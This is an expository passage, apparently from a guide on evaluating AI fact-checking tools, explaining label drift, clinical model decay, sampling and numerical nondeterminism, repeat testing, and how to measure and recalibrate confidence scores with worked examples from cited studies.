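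The researchers calculated the system's confidence from its written reasoning and found that it was low on the newly disputed cases. This pointed them to labels that might need another look, and a review confirmed that 67 were outdated. The paper is inconsistent about how the 67 were found, since elsewhere it attributes their discovery to disagreements that annotators had flagged. The standard for judging the examples had also become stricter, so these labels became outdated even though the facts had not changed.

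Low confidence still helps a newsroom choose which labels to recheck first, but checking only low-confidence labels will miss an outdated one if the tool confidently repeats the old answer. A newsroom should therefore store a reference time with every label and recheck all claims whose answers can change. Niwa and colleagues say their benchmark will need such updates to its evidence and labels.

### Statistical models after deployment

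A fraud screen or sepsis alert can go out of date without any change to the software. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The sepsis system's AUROC fell from 0.80 before deployment to 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that.

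Its risk estimates deteriorated sooner. One common way to describe this fits a line between the predicted risk *p* and the observed risk *q*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the predictions are accurate, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. In the sepsis system, the intercept went from 0.01 to −0.41 and the slope from 0.99 to 0.69 after six months in use. By this formula, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% then had a real risk of about 63%, while one with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%. The system still ranked patients fairly well, but a threshold chosen before deployment now corresponded to a different real risk. Across the four systems, the average slope fell by 0.08 in the first three months.

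Missing and late data were more closely linked to the decline than changes in patient demographics were. In the sepsis system, for example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were more often unavailable when the software made its prediction. The study covers only four systems and cannot prove that the missing data caused the decline. But a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas learning whether a patient had sepsis took three to 14 days, and confirming some other diagnoses took up to eight weeks.

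Monitoring inputs can also reveal a change that nobody has reported. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health provider, uses to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care. After March 2023, a new laboratory kit gradually shifted the results of one blood test, and Clalit's monitoring detected the shift. A similar shift in a more heavily weighted input could have distorted the predictions. Many organisations have no such system, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that occasional manual checks may find a decline in a model's performance only after patients have been harmed.

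Retraining on recent cases can slow the decline. In a simulation, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without. But each retraining produces a new model, so the hospital has to recheck the threshold and error rates before relying on it.

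## Repeating the same question

A tool can also change its verdict when the facts stay the same. If the Brackwell checker returns "refuted" on Monday and "not enough information" on Tuesday for the same claim, the cause may be randomness in how the model chooses words, a rounding difference, different search results or a new model.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

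*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose that, when the judge is about to write its verdict, the token that begins "refuted" scores 0.5 higher than the one that begins "not enough information", and all others score far lower. At a temperature of 1, the verdict is "refuted" 62% of the time. At 0.2, it is "refuted" 92% of the time. At 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

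The randomly sampled token that decides the verdict may come long before the verdict itself. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that one different token can change a search query, and with it the evidence that the model reads afterwards.

Users cannot always turn sampling off. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support a custom temperature. OpenRouter, which provides access to models from many companies, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, so a developer who sets it to 0 may wrongly believe the setting works.

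### Rounding and server load

Verdicts can vary even at a temperature of 0, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of addition. In double precision, a common 64-bit format:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

The computer stores numbers near −10¹⁶ in steps of 2, so it rounds −10¹⁶ + 1 back to −10¹⁶. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which are much coarser. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which two such formats store as 1.0.

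The order of addition changes because servers process requests from several users together, in batches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, points out that a graphics chip returns the same result when it repeats exactly the same calculation, but that the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at a temperature of 0, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts diverged from there.

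*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities behind such differences. The study ran ten questions 50 times each on small open models, in batches with other questions. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Larger batches increased the variation, while the choice of model or chip made little difference.

The formula for the probabilities explains the pattern. If a token's score shifts by a small amount *d*, its probability shifts by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0.25*d* when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01*d* when *p* is 0.99. Rounding is therefore most likely to change a verdict when the judge gives two verdicts similar probabilities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern in the final verdicts of Jev, the model that can only choose from a fixed set of answers. In five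 passes over one set of grading decisions, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Small numerical differences are more likely to change a long answer than a short one. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. For a small DeepSeek model that reasons at length, the standard deviation in accuracy across the twelve set-ups on a set of competition mathematics problems was 9 percentage points with 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit. On a second mathematics test, the standard deviation with 16-bit arithmetic was only about 1 point.

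### Changing search results and model updates

A tool that searches the web may receive different evidence each time. Suppose the regulator's report on Brackwell ranks eighth on Monday and ninth on Tuesday, and the packet has room for eight passages. The judge receives the decisive document only on Monday. A site that fails to respond in time can have the same effect. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the search results so that a developer can replay them. If the verdict still changes when the judge receives the saved packet again, the search is not the cause.

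The model behind a tool can change too. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated that model at least four times between June and November 2026. It announces these updates and recommends other models for finished products, but people who use a tool built on "chat-latest" may never see the announcements.

Using a more specific model name only partly protects against changes between runs. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without renaming the models, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Researchers can also lose track of which version they tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" in its main tests without recording which version answered.

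### Ten identical prompts

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested how consistently ChatGPT judges the same statement. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, using the result reported in the article as the reference label. They gave the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis, to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and to GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

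| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The 2025 paper reports that ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses and changed its answer on only about 13%. It was right every time on 72.9% and wrong every time on 13.9%. The paper presents the 72.9% figure as evidence of inconsistency, which encourages the common misreading that ChatGPT contradicted itself on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. That quarter includes the hypotheses it consistently got wrong, which make up roughly half of those with any error. Repeating the question could not have exposed these errors, because the answer never changed.

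The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Let *s* be the share of hypotheses that the studies supported and *a* the model's accuracy on those. For 2025:

0.80 = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × 0.164

Since *a* cannot be more than 1, *s* must be at least (0.80 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or 76%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini did at most four points better, and possibly no better. Cicek and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that a guess is right half the time, which reduces 80% to an "effective" accuracy of 60%. The same correction with the always-"true" program's score as the baseline gives at most 16%.

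This also casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. The model averaged 9.3 correct answers out of ten on hypotheses that one thing affects another through a third, 8.2 on simple effects, and 7.4 on effects that depend on some condition. Cicek and colleagues attribute the lowest score to weak conditional reasoning. But a model that nearly always answers "true" will score highest on whichever kind of hypothesis the studies supported most often.

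The researchers acknowledge that a hypothesis can be true even if one study fails to support it. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards, and GPT-5 mini was a smaller version of GPT-5, so the flip rates should not be applied to current tools.

### Newer repeat tests

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a list. Each model attempted every task six times. The tasks came in families of four, each with an original and three variants that changed the names, order or layout.

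| Model | Right on a single run | Four runs of one task mix right and wrong | Right on all 16 runs (four for each task in a family) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

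The third column is the published chance that at least one of four runs is right minus the published chance that all four are. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely got the same question right on one run and wrong on another, so nearly all its errors recurred on every run. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from tasks that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from tasks it failed only sometimes. Refusals count as failures, which lowered the Claude models' scores somewhat.

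These rates probably overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. The tasks also involved no web search, which would add another source of variation.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a test closer to verification. Four models judged which of two answers was better, repeating each comparison ten times with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. On one benchmark, any two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the comparisons, while two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 5% and 10%. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed. On the comparisons where they did, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which implies that all the disagreement came from roughly one comparison in eight.

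A stable average can hide such changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught nine of 18 flawed items in one test and eight in a retest, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. In the retest, it missed four flaws it had caught before and caught three it had missed.

### How to run a repeat test

The number of repeats needed depends on how rare a change the user wants to detect, and the formula behind the rule of three applies here. If a tool gives a different verdict on 30% of runs, the change will go undetected in 17% of five-run tests and 3% of ten-run tests. By the same 5% standard, a tool that gives ten identical verdicts could still give a different one on up to about 26% of runs.

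A newsroom could run 100 of its test claims five times each to learn how often the tool changes its answer. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for benchmarks. For a single high-stakes claim, ten runs are a reasonable minimum. Each run should start in a new session, so that the earlier answer is not part of the model's input, and the runs should be spread over different times of day because server load varies. The tester should also check that the tool is not returning a stored answer.

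The test has to use the product people will use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared chatbots with the same models accessed through the developer interface (API). Repeated runs agreed less in the chatbot in 50 of 63 comparisons. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the largest reported gap was on a common-sense reasoning test, where reliability was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chatbot.

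Repeating a question word for word is not enough to test consistency, because users will word the same claim differently. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to label the same statement again inside a differently worded template. A Claude Opus model changed its label on 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, while GPT-4o changed its label on 44% and 7%. The order of the material can matter too. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when researchers repeated a comparison, but switching the order of the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts on one benchmark. The switch changed only 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts.

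For an important claim, a user could add five paraphrases and run each one twice. A second person should check that the paraphrases all mean the same as the original claim. "Brackwell recalled the formula after inspectors found salmonella" is not a paraphrase, because with "after" the sentence no longer means that salmonella was the cause.

For every run, the tester should record the model version, date and search setting, as in any test, along with:

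- the exact wording, the time of day and any other settings
- the verdict and confidence score, including refusals and runs that failed
- the sources, quotations and reasons.

The reasons for a verdict belong in the record because they can change while the verdict stays the same. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that verdicts on whether a text followed its instructions were more than 99% stable, but the evidence the models cited for them varied widely.

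A test report should give the share of claims that received the same verdict on every run and the range of accuracy across runs. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) does this for 428 software issue reports, which every model classified three times. The range matters when comparing tools. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical runs of a test of how well models back clinical claims with quotations. A buyer who ran each of two tools only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for a real advantage.

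If ten runs on Brackwell return "refuted" seven times and "not enough information" three times, the user should compare the sources behind the verdicts. The search may have missed the regulator's report in the last three, in which case "refuted" is better supported. Taking the majority verdict can remove occasional errors, but not those that the tool makes most of the time. Repeating the question also cannot show whether a different model would agree.

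### Fixed seeds and deterministic serving

A seed is a number that sets the starting point for the software's random draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens. But a seed does not prevent rounding differences, new search results or model updates. Microsoft promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output when developers set a seed in its model service. It advises them to watch a code called the system fingerprint to help detect changes in the system behind the model.

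Deterministic serving handles the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order for every batch. When Thinking Machines used it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster system, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes fixing the batch size instead and protecting only the requests that need repeatable results. An organisation that runs its own model can adopt such methods, but a customer of an online service depends on the provider to do so.

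Repeatable verdicts have advantages. A developer who changes one validation rule and reruns a case can be sure that any difference comes from the rule. An agency can reproduce the result that a claimant is appealing against, provided it has saved the evidence and kept the old model.

But repeatability can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a judge would answer "refuted" in 55% of runs and "not enough information" in the other 45%. With a fixed seed and deterministic serving, it gives the same answer every time, so the user can't see that the other answer was almost as likely. Testers should therefore repeat the question with different seeds before fixing one.

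A model can also repeat a wrong verdict without a fixed seed. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false claims that misrepresented real scientific studies. Each model was given the full text of the relevant study and judged every claim three times. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict all three times on every claim, but labelled only 44.6% of the claims incorrect. GPT-5 was consistent on 72.6% of the claims, and 74.6% of its verdicts were right. Choosing between the two on consistency alone would therefore have favoured the model that missed more than half of the false claims. The test included no true claims, so it did not measure how often either model would wrongly reject one.

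## Reading the confidence score

The results page for Brackwell gives the verdict "refuted" with a confidence of 0.87. The meaning of that score depends on how the tool produced it and whether anyone has compared such scores with the share of verdicts that turned out to be right.

### Where the number comes from

Some tools report token probabilities, such as the one the judge gave to the token that begins "refuted". For an answer of *n* tokens, the tool can multiply the probabilities and take the *n*th root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long:

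confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A confidence score based on token probabilities measures how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely they are to be true. Written reasoning widens this difference. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model's reasoning has named option C as the answer, the probability of the final "C" no longer reflects the model's earlier uncertainty. Many commercial services also hide token probabilities.

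Other tools ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the number as it does any other text, and the number follows human habits such as rounding. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict how long people would live, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from models that reason at length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that chat-trained models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

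A tool can also run the same model on a question several times and report the share of runs that agree. If seven runs out of ten return "refuted", the score is 0.7. This score shows whether answers vary between runs, but it does not reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

Finally, a developer can train a separate estimator, which must be trained on past verdicts that people have marked right or wrong. The estimator can use information the judge doesn't report, such as the model's internal activity, and it can learn that the tool is unreliable on, say, legal claims. It may be of little use for kinds of error that its training examples don't contain.

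None of these methods is best for every task and model. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three of them on automated grading and found that stated confidence was the best calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) improved calibration on three fact-checking datasets by combining a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored individual claims from longer answers and found that an agreement-based score did better than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro but worse for GPT-4o.

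One product may return two different scores. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) examined Laya, a model that chooses from options the user supplies. Its outputs include the probability of the chosen option and a separate "confidence" score, which usually measures how concentrated the probabilities are across all the options. On 1,040 questions, the probability averaged 0.718 and the "confidence" 0.469, while Laya was right 68.8% of the time. Anyone who read the "confidence" score as a probability would have thought the model much less accurate than it was. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how the tool calculates its score before comparing it with any other figure.

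### Measuring calibration

Suppose a newsroom checks ten verdicts from a tool that returns only two scores.

| Confidence score | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The tool is overconfident in both rows. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts. If band *i* holds *n*ᵢ of the *N* verdicts, with an average score of *c*ᵢ and a share *a*ᵢ right:

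ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15. Real scores take many values, so testers usually group them into ten bands of equal width, and the choice of bands can change the ECE.

The Brier score needs no bands. It compares each score *p*ᵢ with the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

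A right verdict at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten verdicts include four right and one wrong at 0.9, and two right and three wrong at 0.6, so the sum is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. A perfect score is 0, and a tool that returned 0.5 for everything would score 0.25.

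ECE is exaggerated in small tests because the share of correct verdicts in each band varies by chance. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated scores and found that the ECE could reach about 0.20 on 25 questions, compared with about 0.05 on 681. An ECE of 0.15 from about two dozen cases is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration.

### Calibrated scores that cannot sort

Suppose another tool returns the same ten verdicts, six of them right, and gives each a score of 0.6. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help the user find the four errors. Likewise, a tool that always returns 0.90 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from the scores which 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

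AUROC, which measures how well a sepsis model ranks patients, can also measure how well confidence scores sort right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the share of pairs of a right and a wrong verdict in which the right one scores higher, with each tie counted as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right verdict scores higher in 12 and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. For the tool that always returns 0.6, it is 0.5. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.3 from each would leave it unchanged.

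The Brier score reflects both properties. The tool that always returns 0.6 gets 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.225 of the overconfident tool, whose scores at least separate better verdicts from worse ones.

A model can also get a low calibration error on a task where nearly all its answers are wrong, by giving low confidence to every answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for proofs in theoretical computer science, along with their confidence that a checker would accept each one. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had 2.0% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 1.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, had 18.1% accepted and an error of 10.8%. According to the paper, Opus may have given low confidence to almost everything, so its small error doesn't show that it could tell which of its proofs would be accepted.

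Very easy tasks produce the same effect. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with web search on 95 claims. The model was right on 93, with an ECE of 0.0096 and a Brier score of 0.0213, both excellent for a fact-checker. However, a program that assigned 0.98 to every verdict would have had a slightly better Brier score of 0.0206. Two errors are too few to show whether the confidence scores can separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

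### Averages that hide a weak group

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 verdicts a score of 0.90 each. It is right on 94% of the 900 routine cases and 54% of the 100 rare ones. In total, 846 + 54 = 900 verdicts are right, which is exactly 90%, so the ECE is zero. Someone who uses the tool mainly for rare cases would still see scores of 0.90, even though only 54% of the verdicts on those cases are right.

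Khan and Misri found a milder version of this in Laya. On questions with eleven or more options, its average confidence was 94.7% but it was right on only 72.2%. It was slightly underconfident on those with three to five options, with average confidence of 63.3% and accuracy of 68.7%. These errors partly cancelled out in the ECE across all 1,065 questions, which was 0.073 and looks acceptable. When Khan and Misri calculated the ECE for each group separately and averaged the results, it was 0.143. Language models had written and labelled the questions, so the gaps on real cases could be larger or smaller.

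Sorting verdicts by confidence score will not reveal a group that the tool often gets wrong if that group has the same scores as the rest. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, describe a model that gives every answer a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. A person reading the errors would quickly spot the pattern. Testers should therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately for each language, subject and type of claim, as they would when measuring error rates.

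The same problem can arise within a single verdict. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that one score for a whole answer is too coarse when the answer mixes correct and incorrect statements. Brackwell's 0.87 could come more from the founding date and the recall, which are easy to confirm, than from the disputed cause. A separate score for each statement would be more useful to the supermarket.

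### How well models state their confidence

Buyers will seldom find calibration figures in a developer's own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration. Most evidence about calibration comes from outside researchers.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but too little, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In the questions about lifespan, for example, each model guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For one year, the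 average stated chance was 34.2%, while the actual chance, according to American life tables, was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with three runs per model. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

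As a second comparison, the last column below shows *a*(1 − *a*), the Brier score a model with accuracy *a* would get if its confidence score were always *a*.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
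| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but Gemini owed more of it to accuracy and Opus more to how well its confidence tracked whether it was right. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its confidence still carried useful information, since a fixed 67% would have scored worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored no better than a fixed 69% would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a fixed number. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and the high-confidence answers were not much more likely to be right.

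The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The test also involved no retrieved evidence. A model that accurately estimates whether its answers from memory are correct may still misjudge whether a set of documents is enough to confirm or refute a claim.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Calibration often improves with model size and with more reasoning. In the same test, the larger model of each generation had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller one. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but did not improve further with high effort.

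The lifespan questions give clearer evidence because all the models were about equally accurate on them. The five reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.037, while the six chat models averaged 52.8% and 0.150. The reasoning models' confidence scores therefore matched their accuracy more closely. The chat group included some small and older models, however, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

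The problem persists in newer models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, and found that all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated in a text-only companion test, had a gap of 10.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the widest gap was 59.6 points. Flash-Lite, the worst model in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, was also one of Google's more recent releases.

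Confidence scores may be unreliable partly because of how developers train models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later training on instructions and human ratings makes their calibration worse. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when uncertain will score higher than one that abstains.

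### Errors at high confidence

Users rely most on verdicts with high confidence scores, so errors in those verdicts do the most harm. In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou examined such errors in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They removed a stretch of steps from each of 200 proofs and asked 24 models to fill the gap or report that nothing could fill it. Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. A program checked the answers, so the results did not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

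Arkoudas and Batzoglou translated the ratings into probabilities, with 4 as 75% and 5 as 95%. For almost every model, the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy were at those two levels. Only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.2, at 0.12 to 0.13. At level 5, the gap was under one percentage point for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Opus. The translation is partly arbitrary, since a rating of 4 need not correspond to 75%, but models whose most confident answers were mostly wrong would be poorly calibrated under any reasonable translation.

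Some of these errors resemble a fact-checker's "not enough information" verdict. DeepSeek-V3 labelled more than 150 gaps impossible to fill when a solution existed, usually with a confidence of 4. According to many of its explanations, it had stopped trying because the problem was complex. A confident answer that no solution exists can therefore result from a failed search as well as from one that showed there was nothing to find.

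Trusting an overconfident score can lead to large losses. If a model reports 95% confidence, a fair bet on its answer would risk $19 to win $1. If the model is right only 70% of the time at that score, the bet loses an average of $5 (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $19 = −$5). A newsroom takes a similar risk when it prints a serious accusation because a verification tool returned 0.95.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues reported a case in which a model's stated probabilities were far too high but still informative. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. They then removed problems that were unclear, badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model solved nine of these, and the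 researchers had the solutions checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. Its scores were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest-scoring problems, but would have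 been wrong to expect most of them to be solved.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from selection, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will tend to keep the ones it has overrated. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only nine successes and some of the problems were related. The scores were forecasts made before the work began, whereas a fact-checker rates a verdict it has already reached. Those ratings can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Sánchez's data-room test, the models' confidence did not identify every wrong answer.

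### Recalibrating on held-out cases

If a tool's scores are consistently too high, its developer or user can correct them. They collect cases with known answers, find an adjustment that makes the scores match how often the tool was right, and check it on cases that weren't used to find it.

The best-known method is temperature scaling. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated and that adjusting a single number, *T*, worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. It is the same temperature that controls sampling, but here it changes the reported probability and not the choice of answer. For a verdict that is either right or wrong, it turns a score *p* into a new score *q*:

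log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = (1 / *T*) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A *T* of 2 lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81 and one of 0.60 to 0.55. A *T* below 1 moves scores away from 0.5 instead. Platt scaling, another common method, also adds a constant to the right-hand side, which gives the same kind of line that described the drifting sepsis system.

In the example with ten verdicts, the ideal correction replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. The ECE falls from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20, but the AUROC remains 0.71 because the verdicts keep the same order. The remaining Brier score of 0.20 comes from differences between verdicts that the confidence score doesn't capture. Dey and colleagues make this point with the minutes-and-hours example. If the model had originally returned 0.9 for every answer, lowering the score to 0.8 would cut the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, but the user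 still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

A single correction can also worsen calibration. When Khan and Misri applied one temperature to all of Laya's answers, the ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite adjustments. A separate temperature for each group reduced the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. Ten labelled questions per group were enough to reduce it to 0.089.

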